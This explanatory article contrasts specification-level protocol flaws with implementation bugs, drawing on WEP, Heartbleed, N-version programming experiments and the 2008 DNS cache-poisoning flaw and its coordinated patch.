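# Specification-Level Flaws That Defeat Implementation Diversity

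## What is a specification-level flaw?

A specification-level flaw is a weakness in the agreed design of a system, rather than a mistake in one of the programs that implement it. Programs that follow the design correctly can all have the weakness, whoever wrote them. In July 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky announced such a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as google.com into numerical network addresses. He told reporters that with a design bug, the system is behaving as it is supposed to, so "the same bug will show up in vendor after vendor after vendor". *DNS Flaw Leaves Major Internet Security Hole* (Prince, 2008) reports him as saying that this one affected Microsoft, Cisco, the BIND server software and everybody else.

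Engineers often protect a network by running several independently written programs, so that a bug in one leaves the others working. This protection, called implementation diversity, assumes that the programs have different bugs.

### Protocols and their requirement words

A protocol is a set of rules by which computers exchange messages. The specification is the document that defines the rules, and an implementation is a program that puts them into practice. In many protocols, one program, the client, contacts another, the server, with a request, and the server answers. The two often begin with a handshake, in which they agree on keys and settings. Many designs also depend on a nonce, a number that a program should use only once, so that an attacker gains nothing from old messages.

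Some attackers only listen, but a "man in the middle" sits between the two parties, A and B. *A Case for Exploit-Robust and Attack-Aware Protocol RFCs* (Pothamsetty and Mateti, 2006) describes how this attacker poses as B to A and as A to B, so that each believes it has verified the other. All their traffic then passes through the attacker, who can record and alter it.

Most Internet specifications are published as Requests for Comments (RFCs), and many of them use a fixed vocabulary for obligations, defined in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997). MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may ignore for valid reasons in particular circumstances, after weighing the full implications. MAY marks an optional item. One vendor can include it and another can leave it out, but each must be prepared to work with the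 other's product. A later update specified that the words carry these meanings only when they are in capitals.

A program that departs from a SHOULD for a good reason still conforms to the specification, so conforming programs vary, and some are safer than others. Bradner warned that the security effects of ignoring a MUST or a SHOULD "may be very subtle", and that most implementers will not have taken part in the discussions that produced the specification.

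### Geer's argument about diversity

Dan Geer, a security researcher who was principal author of a 2003 report on the dangers of software monopoly, strongly supported diversity, but in *Vulnerable Compliance* (2010) he described a limit to it. The overwhelming majority of vulnerabilities come from implementation mistakes, and diversity works against those because an attack that brings down one program won't necessarily bring down the next. Geer wrote that "implementation diversity quenches cascade failure, but only for implementation-dependent flaws". If a vulnerability comes from complying with the standard, a second vendor's compliant product will have it too.

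Success makes the problem worse, because a useful protocol spreads and people use it for purposes its designers never considered. Its flaws therefore tend to emerge when a great deal already depends on it. Repair is also slow. Version 4 of Kerberos, a protocol for proving identity on a network, became available in 1988, and its formal retirement took 16 years. Robert Morris noticed in 1985 that an attacker could guess the sequence numbers of TCP, the protocol that carries most Internet connections, and a corrective RFC followed in 1996. Geer considered several responses, including expiry dates for standards and forced retirement of old protocols. The most general was to calculate how long an update would take to reach every device and, if that was too long, either speed up the updates or depend less on the service.

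Not all of Geer's examples clearly fit the argument. One is SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, in which researchers at Oulu University found pervasive flaws in 2002. Geer attributed those flaws to complexity, not to rules that forced anyone to be insecure. Geer thought the world had been lucky with TCP, because the standard could have made guessing trivial but did not. The Wi-Fi protocol WEP is the only example for which Geer wrote that complying with the standard "ensured insecurity".

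### WEP, where compliance ensured insecurity

Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP) was the first encryption scheme in 802.11, the Wi-Fi standard. Its stated goals were to prevent casual eavesdropping, control access to the network, and stop tampering with messages. Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner showed in *Intercepting Mobile Communications* (2001) that it achieved none of them.

To send a message M, a WEP device computes a checksum c(M) and attaches it, which gives the plaintext P. It then feeds a secret key k and a 24-bit number v, the initialisation vector or IV, into a cipher called RC4. The cipher produces a long run of pseudorandom bits, the keystream. The device combines plaintext and keystream by exclusive-or (XOR, written ⊕), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree:

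C = P ⊕ RC4(v, k)

It transmits C along with v, which anyone can read. The receiver knows k, generates the same keystream and XORs it away. In this scheme the IV does the job of a nonce. If it ever repeats under the same key, an eavesdropper can XOR the two ciphertexts, and the keystream cancels out:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

Anyone who knows one of the two messages can now read the other, and Internet traffic is predictable enough to supply many good guesses.

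The IV was certain to repeat, because 24 bits allow only about 16.8 million values. A busy access point that sends 1,500-byte packets at 5 megabits per second sends about 417 packets a second, so it runs out of new values in about 11 hours. Most networks used a single key for everyone and rarely changed it. Because the standard fixed the length of the IV, Borisov and colleagues concluded that "no compliant implementation can avoid it". Several manufacturers had lengthened the secret key from 40 bits to 104, which made it far harder to guess but didn't prevent repeats, since the number of keystreams under one key depends only on the IV.

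The checksum failed for a separate reason. WEP used CRC-32, a code for detecting random transmission errors, which satisfies c(x ⊕ y) = c(x) ⊕ c(y). To flip chosen bits of a message M, an attacker XORs the intercepted ciphertext with Δ, the pattern of flips, followed by c(Δ). The receiver decrypts the result to M ⊕ Δ, finds a correct checksum and accepts it. The attacker needs neither the key nor the full content of the message. Careful programming could not prevent this attack. Preventing it required a keyed message authentication code, a kind of checksum that only someone with the secret key can compute, and WEP had none.

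Getting rid of WEP took far longer than breaking it. CWNP's *Watch Out! It's Now Obsolete* reports that WEP's status changed from "deprecated" to "obsolete" around the 2020 revision of the standard. An IEEE working-group paper from November 2022 was still addressing a request to delete it from the text.

### Heartbleed, where the specification was right

Heartbleed, which became public in April 2014, did comparable damage, but its cause was a bug in an implementation. The bug was in OpenSSL, a library (ready-made code that other programs call) for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. In a TLS extension named Heartbeat, one party sends some content along with its length, and the other sends the content back to show that it is still present. OpenSSL did not check the stated length against the content that had arrived. An attacker could therefore send almost nothing, give a length of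 up to 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever lay next in the server's memory, sometimes including passwords and secret keys. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten et al., 2014) estimated that 24–55% of popular encrypted websites were initially vulnerable.

Yet the specification, *Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Heartbeat Extension* (Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams, 2012), covers this case. It requires a receiver to silently discard any message whose length field is too large, which the vulnerable versions of OpenSSL failed to do. Codenomicon, a security firm whose engineers were among those who found the bug, answers "No" in its Q&A *The Heartbleed Bug* when asked whether this was a design flaw in TLS.

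Durumeric and colleagues scanned for Heartbleed by sending servers a malformed request that the specification requires them to reject, and recording which ones answered. This method could not have detected WEP's short IV, because a device with that weakness is following the standard. Other TLS libraries, including GnuTLS and NSS, either discarded the malformed request or did not support Heartbeat, so diversity worked against Heartbleed. A length check in one library fixed the flaw, with no change to the specification.

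### A strict test

WEP's short IV and Heartbleed are easy to tell apart. Many cases are harder, because specifications leave implementers so much room. A precise test comes from Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABREAK*, a study of Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard by which AI agents find one another and delegate tasks. They call a party fully compliant if it obeys every MUST and every SHOULD and also switches on every safeguard that the specification offers as a MAY. A protocol-level vulnerability then has three parts:

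- The attack trace is a sequence of steps, each of which the protocol allows and a fully compliant party can take.
- The violated property is a security goal that the specification itself states.
- The missing primitive is the mechanism whose absence lets the attack succeed.

A flaw also counts as specification-level only if no existing rule, of any strength, already prevents the attack. Lotfi and colleagues discarded four of their own candidates on manual review because they failed this condition.

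WEP's checksum easily qualifies as a specification-level flaw. In the trace, an attacker intercepts a frame, XORs a chosen change onto it and sends it on. This violates data integrity, one of WEP's three stated goals, and the missing primitive is a keyed authentication code. However, the attacker in the A2A study is an authenticated participant who also follows the rules, whereas someone forging WEP frames is an outsider without a key, so the definition needs to be adjusted. For older protocols, it makes more sense to require full compliance only from the defenders and let the attacker do anything short of breaking the underlying cryptography.

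The test's weak point is its reliance on stated goals. RIP version 1, an early protocol by which routers share routes, had no authentication, and Pothamsetty and Mateti list it as open to spoofing. Under the strict test, that counts as a flaw only if guaranteeing genuine routes was one of the specification's goals, so a design with no security goals could never have a flaw. The condition does impose some discipline, because without it a critic could call any absent feature a vulnerability.

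### From required flaws to shared bugs

The cases in the following sections, from DNS to AI agents, fall on a scale from faults the specification forces on every implementation to faults unrelated to it.

Required flaws, which a program can avoid only by breaking the specification, are at one end. WEP's 24-bit IV and its checksum are examples. Such a flaw meets the strict test whenever it defeats a stated goal, because following the specification more closely doesn't avoid it.

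A permitted flaw is one that the specification allows but does not require, so a more cautious program can avoid it and still conform. WEP supplies two examples, and the strict test treats them differently. The standard only recommended changing the IV after every packet, so a device could use one IV forever and still conform. The test excludes that device's weakness because the device ignored a SHOULD. The cards that Borisov and colleagues examined did change the IV after every packet, but they reset it to zero whenever someone inserted the card into a laptop, and so repeatedly reused the low-numbered keystreams. Their weakness passes the test, even though a more careful manufacturer could have reduced it, because the cards followed the recommendation and the standard had no rule about where to start.

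A flaw that a specification permits but does not require can still do harm, even though it falls outside the test. Later specifications of the routing protocols OSPF and BGP added authentication but did not require its use, and Pothamsetty and Mateti could not tell how many installations had turned it on. An option given to one party can also constrain another. WEP allowed senders to repeat IVs, and Borisov and colleagues pointed out that every receiver therefore had to accept repeats or risk failing to work with compliant devices. This came close to requiring the flaw in receivers, and it let an attacker who had learned a single keystream keep injecting forged traffic with it indefinitely.

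Ambiguity is different because it makes programs diverge. Vendors interpreted the rules for special characters in MIME, the format for e-mail attachments, differently, which led to vulnerabilities. The TCP specification did not explain how to treat illegal combinations of control flags, so operating systems respond differently, and attackers use the responses to identify the system. An ambiguity passes the strict test only if both readings conform to the specification and the disagreement between them defeats a stated goal.

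Independent programmers can also make the same coding error. Pothamsetty and Mateti argue that specifications encourage such errors, because implementers treat whatever is left unspecified as "design freedom". In their example, the RFC for ISAKMP, a protocol for agreeing on keys, defined a length field without giving a minimum or a maximum, and the OpenBSD implementation failed to validate the length it received. They propose writing RFCs that force implementers to make such checks. Heartbleed suggests that a written rule does not always do this, because OpenSSL's code lacked a check that the specification required with a MUST, though the rule may well have helped the developers of other libraries. Errors of this sort remain implementation flaws however many vendors make them, since a correct program for the same specification would not have them.

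A bug in a shared library is the kind of flaw furthest from the specification, but from outside it can look the most like a design flaw. Durumeric and colleagues surveyed server products and found that Heartbleed affected the web servers Apache and Nginx, the mail server Postfix, the database MySQL, the OpenVPN software and a Bitcoin client. These products came from different developers, but they all relied on OpenSSL, the library that contained the bug. Microsoft's web server did not use OpenSSL and was not affected. Copied code has the same effect. Pothamsetty and Mateti attribute a buffer overflow in Telnet, an old remote-login protocol, to an RFC that set no limit on the size of options, but the vulnerable programs all descended from the BSD version of Unix and processed those options in the same function.

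## How much does implementation diversity help when the specification is shared?

N-version programming uses implementation diversity inside a single system. Several teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to one another. The system runs all N programs on every input, compares their outputs and acts on the majority answer. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis introduced the method in 1977, conjecturing that teams working separately would seldom make the same mistake.

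Implementation diversity would help greatly if programs failed independently, meaning that one program's failure on an input did not change the probability that another would fail on it. Two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand would then fail together on one in a million. This prospect attracted designers of aircraft controls and reactor shutdown systems. Avizienis also suggested that voting on the programs' outputs could make up for testing each program less, which would recover some of the cost of writing several.

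### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested statistically whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program takes simulated radar echoes, works out which of 15 mostly geometric conditions hold, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the faults the programs had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and recorded a failure whenever any of a program's 241 output values differed from those of a reference program.

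Individually the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

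Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the programs' limited precision. More than one tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also qualifies. Knight and Leveson considered these implementation flaws, caused by a weak grasp of numerical analysis and geometry. They did not blame the specification, which they had rewritten after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities.

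The experiment could not have detected a flaw in the requirements, because the reference program followed the same requirements as the other 27 programs. If the requirements had been wrong, all 28 programs would have agreed and the tests would have recorded a success.

Avizienis and several former students objected. They called the student programmers' process casual, thought 200 acceptance tests far too few, and pointed to their own UCLA study, in which six teams wrote flight-control software in six languages. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), answered that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA group had not tested for independence. Its specification was also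 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the teams little to do differently.

Meanwhile, a NASA-led group had collected the same kind of data from 20 programs written at four universities, using a development method close to UCLA's. According to Knight and Leveson, its report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, again rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The critics had no data on independence to counter these two results.

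Knight and Leveson's figures show that diversity helped, and they never concluded that it was useless. The average failure rate was 0.0007 for one program and 0.00004 for a vote among three. In the NASA data it fell from 0.006 to 0.0002. These are averages, but Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in *Modelling software design diversity* that some of the three-program systems in the 1986 data were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

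### The same experiment with AI coding agents

N-version programming was rare because it was expensive, and AI coding agents have made it much cheaper. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to agents from several vendors and obtained 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests. These programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Voting still reduced the mean number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and about two-thirds of the possible groups never failed.

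Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to places where the specification is hard or ambiguous. Knight and Leveson, whose earlier experiment used the same specification, found no ambiguity behind the common faults. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a requirement can be exact and still be one that many programmers or models get wrong.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) evaluates 12 language models on 224 contest problems with precise statements, which should make ambiguity a minor factor. A vote among three programs achieved only 43% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. The figure fell below 30% when one model wrote all three. Changing the model mattered much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

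### The floor that a shared flaw sets

Now add a mistake in the specification itself. Suppose that it strikes with probability q and that every program then fails, because every program follows the specification. The rest of the time, with probability 1 − q, let the programs be as good as the 1977 conjecture hoped, so that each fails independently with probability p. All N then fail together with probability pᴺ, and overall:

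P(all N fail) = q + (1 − q)pᴺ

Adding programs shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change the first. The table uses q = 0.0001 and p = 0.01. Its last column gives the chance that at least one program fails, which is q + (1 − q)(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ).

| Programs (N) | All fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.0200 |
| 3 | 0.000101 | 0.0298 |
| 4 | 0.00010001 | 0.0395 |

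The second program makes total failure about 50 times less likely, the third halves the remaining probability, and the fourth reduces it by about 1%. Adding more programs can never bring it below 0.0001. With three programs in place, halving q would reduce the probability more than adding a thousand more programs.

The flaw is also hard to notice beforehand. It causes only about 1% of a single program's failures, so testing one program will mostly turn up failures with other causes. But it causes half of the cases where two programs fail together and 99% of the cases where three do.

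In practice nobody knows q. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 46,000 failure-free trials to show, with 99% confidence, that a failure probability is no worse than 0.0001, assuming the tester can recognise a failure. Life-critical systems need far lower failure rates, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at those rates either.

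An operator who wants a service to stay up cares about the first risk in the table, because one working server is enough to answer requests. The second risk matters when the servers all hold copies of a secret, because an attacker needs to break into only one of them, and each additional program gives the attacker another one to try. Adding programs therefore lowers the first risk but raises the second. The same distinction matters when combining two encryption algorithms, and in networks where mere disagreement between programs does harm.

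### Why some inputs defeat everyone

The calculation above treats everything except the specification flaw as independent, but the experiments contradict that assumption. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already given a reason to expect dependence. They considered all the programs that programmers might write for a specification and defined θ(x) as the proportion that would fail on input x, so a high θ(x) means a difficult input.

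Pick two programs separately from that population. On a given input x, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that the system might meet gives:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Here E stands for the average over inputs and Var for the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. The first term is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Two teams can therefore work in isolation and still produce programs that tend to fail on the same inputs, because one program's failure is evidence that the input was hard.

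Littlewood and colleagues give a small example with five possible inputs. No program fails on the first, which arrives 99% of the time. On each of the other four, the probability that a randomly chosen program fails is between 0.1 and 0.7. Overall, a single program fails with probability 0.0058. If two programs failed independently, both would fail with probability 0.0000336, but the actual probability is 0.0037, about 110 times higher.

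A required flaw is the extreme case, in which θ(x) = 1. If that holds on a fraction q of inputs and θ(x) = p on all the others, the average of θᴺ is q + (1 − q)pᴺ, the formula in the previous section. The model covers this case only if "failure" means failing at the system's purpose. If failure means departing from the specification, as in the 1986 experiment, a program with a required flaw counts as correct on those inputs, and θ(x) = 0.

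Permitted flaws fall in between, and their effect depends heavily on how outputs are combined. Suppose 60% of implementers would choose an unsafe option that the specification allows. With three independent teams, the chance that all of them choose it is about 22%, and the chance that a majority does is about 65%. As more teams join, the first figure keeps falling and the second rises towards certainty. Eckhardt and Lee used the same 60% figure to show how a larger vote can be worse than a single program.

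All of this assumes that inputs arrive at random, but an attacker chooses them. Someone who has found an input with θ(x) = 1 can send it every time, however small q is. In security, q measures how likely people are to find the flaw by accident, and is little help in estimating the damage afterwards.

Eckhardt and Lee's result also assumes that all the programs come from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use deliberately different methods, such as different languages or ways of testing. Methods A and B then have their own difficulty functions, and the variance gives way to a covariance:

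P(both fail) = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard under method A tend to be easy under method B, and the pair then fails together less often than two independent programs would. Evidence that this happens in practice is thin. Littlewood and colleagues report a positive correlation between the results of the two universities' programs in the Knight and Leveson data, and a negative one only in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which they consider contrived. No choice of method can remove the floor on joint failures, because θA and θB are both 1 on the inputs where the specification forces a failure.

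### Disagreement as an alarm

A system can compare programs without voting on their outputs. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, whose slat and flap controls ran two different programs and disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. Swedish State Railways used a similar design around Gothenburg, where signals turned red if two programs gave different results. Both designs need a safe state to fall back on. They also reduce the second risk in the table to a nuisance, since a failure in only one program stops a train instead of misdirecting it.

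N-variant systems apply this idea to attacks. Software automatically makes altered copies of one program, so there is no need for several teams. The system sends every input to all the copies, and a monitor checks for differences in behaviour. In one version, two copies use separate ranges of memory addresses, so any address valid in one is invalid in the other. An attack that relies on a particular address may work on the first copy, but the same input crashes the second, and the monitor stops both before any reply goes out. Knowing how the copies differ doesn't help attackers, since they must still send the same input to both.

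Running copies of a program that are deliberately made to differ gives a much firmer guarantee than using versions written by separate teams, but only against the kinds of attack the differences were designed to catch. For example, copies that arranged their memory differently would probably have exposed Heartbleed, because each would have returned different leftover data.

The monitor cannot detect an attack that exploits a flaw in the specification. The copies must behave identically on every normal input, or the alarm would go off constantly, and an attack on a faulty rule consists of normal inputs. For example, a forged WEP frame with a matching checksum is valid under the standard, so every copy accepts it and does the same thing next, leaving no difference for the monitor to detect. Engineering the copies better would not expose the flaw, because it would only make them agree more closely.

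### What would count as a different specification?

Researchers have tried to vary the specification as well as the code. Knight and Leveson describe a project by Ramamoorthy and colleagues that produced two independent specifications in a formal language and checked them against each other mathematically before anyone wrote a program. This can catch a mistake that appears in only one of the specifications. In another experiment, Kelly and Avizienis used specifications in three different languages, but the same person wrote all three, and Knight and Leveson judged their independence to be "syntactic only". Any misconception that person had would have affected all three specifications.

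Engineers get more protection from using different mechanisms than from implementing the same specification in different ways. An aircraft can carry instruments that estimate its speed or altitude from different physical principles, so a mistaken assumption about one principle need not affect the other. Littlewood and colleagues warn that even this does not justify claiming that the instruments fail independently, because the developers of both may still find the same situations difficult.

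Network protocols have less freedom to differ, because two devices must follow the same rules to communicate. Diversity of specification there usually means adding a second protocol that protects the same data in another way, as TLS did for web traffic on WEP networks. An attacker who defeated WEP's encryption still found the web pages encrypted, and could not alter them unnoticed, because TLS had the keyed authentication code that WEP lacked. But two specifications that differ on one flaw can still share another. TLS connections of that period often used the RC4 cipher, as WEP did, so a sufficiently serious break of RC4 would have damaged both.

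Keeping teams apart can even make the specification worse. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because it would have restricted communication between software engineers and system engineers, which Boeing relied on to catch mistakes in the requirements. In the formula, Boeing was unwilling to risk a higher q to get a lower pᴺ.

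## How did the 2008 DNS flaw work, and how did rival vendors patch it together?

The DNS flaw that Dan Kaminsky found in early 2008 let an outside attacker corrupt the servers that look up addresses. The attacker could then send a bank's customers to a fake website or divert a company's email.

### How a resolver accepts an answer

When someone visits www.example.com, their computer queries a server called a resolver for the address. The resolver works down a hierarchy. A root server refers it to the servers for .com, which refer it to the servers for example.com, which give the answer. The resolver then stores the answer in a cache and reuses it for a period that the domain's owner sets. In cache poisoning, an attacker gets a false answer into the cache, and everyone who uses that resolver to look up the site goes to the wrong address until the answer expires.

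Resolvers usually send their queries over UDP, a protocol that lets anyone put a false return address on a packet. To match replies with queries, the resolver writes a 16-bit transaction number on each query, and the reply must repeat it. The resolver accepts the first reply that fits and ignores the rest. An attacker who cannot see the query has to guess the number from 65,536 possibilities.

A reply must also arrive at the right port, the number a computer uses to determine which program should receive a packet. But as Faber (2008) notes in *Responsible Disclosure*, a set of slides from the CERT Coordination Center, most resolvers picked one port when they started and used it for every later query. An attacker could learn the port by getting the resolver to look up a domain the attacker controlled.

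Researchers had known for years that an attacker could guess the transaction number, but caching made guessing slow. *Recursive DNS Architectures and Vulnerability Implications*, by Dagon, Antonakakis and colleagues, puts the average gap between a query and the genuine reply at about 100 milliseconds. At the paper's example rate of 20,000 packets a second, an attacker can fit 2,000 guesses into that gap, which gives a 3% chance of success. If they all miss, the resolver caches the genuine answer and sends no new query until it expires. If answers stay cached for one day, the attacker would need about 23 days for an even chance of success.

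### Endless names that do not exist

Kaminsky found a way to avoid the wait. The attacker asks the resolver for a name that almost certainly does not exist, such as aaa1.example.com. The resolver has nothing in its cache for that name, so it sends a query, and the attacker floods the resolver with forged replies. If the genuine reply ("no such name") arrives first, the attacker immediately asks for aaa2.example.com, then aaa3, and so on. The 23 attempts that took 23 days now take 2.3 seconds. *Details of the DNS flaw revealed* (Edge, 2008) reports that the attack took less than ten seconds in Kaminsky's own tests.

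The attacker exploits the records that accompany the answer in a DNS reply, since a false address for aaa1.example.com is useless when nobody will ever visit that name. The reply's authority section lists the servers responsible for a domain, and its additional section can supply their addresses. Referrals depend on these extra records, which also save the resolver further queries. The attacker's forged reply lists ns1.example.com as the server responsible for example.com and gives it an address the attacker controls. Once the resolver has cached these records, it sends the attacker every query for names in example.com. The same method works higher up the hierarchy, so a successful attacker could take over .com.

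Resolvers already rejected records outside the part of the hierarchy they had asked about, a defence adopted after an attacker named Eugene Kashpureff padded replies with records for unrelated domains in the 1990s. A reply about aaa1.example.com therefore could not redefine google.com. It could still redefine example.com, because the made-up name belongs to that domain, and a resolver working correctly would accept the change.

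### The odds before and after the patch

The vendors' fix was port randomisation, which means choosing a new, unpredictable port for each query, so that the attacker has to guess the port as well as the transaction number. If there are M possible combinations and the attacker sends n forged packets while queries are open, then approximately:

P(success) = 1 − (1 − 1/M)ⁿ

Before the fix, M was 65,536. According to Faber's slides, the fix added about 14 bits, which raises M to about 2³⁰, or 1.07 billion.

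| Forged packets | Chance of success before | Chance of success after |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14% | 0.0009% |
| 100,000 | 78% | 0.009% |
| 1 million | almost 100% | 0.09% |
| 100 million | almost 100% | 9% |
| 1 billion | almost 100% | 61% |

Other sources give different figures for the fix because resolvers differ in how many ports they can use. The range set aside for temporary use has 16,384 ports, or 14 bits, while a resolver that uses every port above 1023 has 64,512, or almost 16 bits. According to Prince, Kaminsky told reporters to expect 27 to 30 bits in total.

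The fix multiplies the attacker's work by about 16,000, but the chance of success still approaches certainty as the attack continues. At 20,000 packets a second, an even chance of success takes a little over ten hours instead of about two seconds. This agrees well with a test Edge reports, in which Evgeniy Polyakov, a Linux developer, poisoned a patched copy of BIND in under ten hours over a fast local network. Someone attacking across the Internet would usually have less bandwidth, and a flood of hundreds of millions of wrong replies is easy to notice. CERT/CC's official notice of the flaw, *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008), called the attack impractical against a properly patched resolver, but warned that only a change to the protocol could prevent it completely.

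Equipment outside the resolver could also undo the fix. Many networks sit behind a device that performs network address translation, which lets several computers share one public address. To keep track of their connections, the device often replaces each outgoing packet's port with one of its own. If it assigns these ports in sequence, it replaces a patched resolver's random ports with ones an attacker can predict. Faber estimated that this affected 5–10% of systems. Their operators could still be vulnerable after installing the right patch and seeing it work on the server.

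### djbdns, which already randomised its ports

The resolver djbdns did not need the emergency patch because Daniel Bernstein had built in port randomisation years earlier, a measure other researchers had also recommended. The DNS specification fixed the transaction number at 16 bits, so no conforming program could lengthen it, but resolvers were free to change ports. The fast form of Kaminsky's attack therefore exploited a permitted flaw, and implementation diversity protected people who ran djbdns. A slower version exploited a required flaw, so it still worked on every resolver that followed the protocol as it stood, including djbdns.

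The other vendors had reasons not to copy Bernstein. Dagon and colleagues point out that opening a new port for every query adds a lot of work for a busy server and may be too much for small devices. As long as caching forced attackers to wait days between attempts, the extra protection must have seemed not worth the work.

In July 2008, no approved standard required resolvers to use unpredictable ports. CERT/CC could refer vendors only to a draft recommendation. The draft became a standard in January 2009 and made unpredictable ports a MUST. Reusing one port, which was permitted in July 2008, now violates the standard and is therefore an implementation flaw.

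However, djbdns was vulnerable to a birthday attack. If an attacker asked its resolver, dnscache, the same question many times at once, dnscache sent a separate query each time, each with its own number and port. A forged reply had to match only one of them. With D identical queries open, each forged packet has D chances, and the exponent n in the formula becomes D × n. Many rival resolvers had already fixed this weakness by merging duplicate questions into one query.

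Dagon and colleagues tested dnscache on a local network, forging replies from both of a domain's servers. They succeeded after an average of 18.9 million packets when dnscache had room for 512 simultaneous queries, and 5.9 million when it had room for 1,024. The formula predicts about 16 million and 8 million, which is reasonably close given only 16 successes at each setting. At 20,000 packets a second, these attacks would take roughly 16 minutes and 5 minutes.

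Even with the default limit of 200, a forged packet for a domain with one server has about a 1 in 21 million chance of succeeding against djbdns, compared with 1 in 1.07 billion against a patched resolver that merges duplicates. By this measure, djbdns, which had not needed the emergency patch, was about 50 times easier to poison than its newly patched rivals. Dagon and colleagues worked with djbdns developers on a patch that merged the duplicates.

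### Fourteen weeks of secrecy

The vendors needed to release their patches together, because the first to publish would have shown attackers where to look while its competitors' customers were still exposed. In *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026), Katie Moussouris, then at Microsoft, recalls that Kaminsky asked her to help gather the right people. She describes the effort as the first attempt on that scale at coordinated disclosure, in which finders and vendors keep a flaw secret until the fixes are ready.

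CERT heard of the problem on 19 March 2008. On 31 March, 16 researchers met at Microsoft and agreed on port randomisation and a common release date. CERT then contacted about 150 vendors in two rounds. It first sent a survey, without giving details, to find out who had written their own DNS software. It then explained the flaw and the timetable. Notification dates in the CERT/CC notice run from 21 April for Hewlett-Packard and Fujitsu, through 1 May for Cisco and 5 May for Apple, to 6 June for Gentoo Linux.

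The number of vendors overstates how diverse the software was. F5, FreeBSD and BlueCat all shipped BIND or took its patches, so one team's work repaired many products. Some vendors also had trouble finding out what software they shipped. Force10 Networks, for example, first said its products were unaffected and later reversed itself.

The patches came out on 8 July, 14 weeks after the meeting. Kaminsky planned to explain the attack a month later at the Black Hat security conference and asked other researchers not to speculate in the meantime. This was a somewhat reasonable plan because port randomisation makes it harder to forge replies by any method, so reading the new code did not reveal the trick with non-existent names.

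The secret lasted 13 more days. On 21 July, the researcher Halvar Flake published a mostly correct guess. The security firm Matasano, which knew the details, then confirmed his guess in a post, which it quickly withdrew. According to a timeline by DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators and researchers, working attack code appeared on 23 July. By 30 July, attackers had poisoned an AT&T server, and the victims included the person who wrote the first published attack code.

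Fourteen weeks were enough because a patched resolver could work with every existing server, so each operator could upgrade alone and benefit immediately. A flaw that the specification permits is easier to fix in practice than one it requires, because the safer behaviour is already compatible with everything on the network.

### How many operators installed it?

Faber measured patching by checking whether successive queries came from varying ports. Among home computers, 70% were vulnerable at the start and 47% after the first weekend. The vulnerable share of servers fell more slowly. It started at 62%, dropped by about 10 percentage points in the first week and 8 in each week after that, and levelled off at 25% after a month. Faber concluded that the planned 30-day gap between patch and explanation would have been long enough, and that the leak led to attacks before operators had finished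 patching.

Open resolvers, which answer queries from anyone on the Internet, did worse. Dagon and colleagues tested 0.9 million of them and found that 57% always used the same port. Many of these machines probably had no attentive owner, so this result is weak evidence about the resolvers of large Internet providers. But attackers did target them. In the first weeks of August, Dagon and colleagues found 11,050 poisoned records for the bank Washington Mutual and 944 for Amazon. They could not prove that Kaminsky's method had produced these records, but successful poisonings rose sharply after the attack tools appeared, and some attackers had left the tools' default addresses unchanged.

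### Recovering the randomness, and signing the records

Port randomisation works only while both the port and the transaction number stay secret. An attacker who can discover the port separately needs at most about 82,000 guesses, 16,384 for the port plus 65,536 for the transaction number. Guessing both together could take up to 1.07 billion, because the possibilities multiply.

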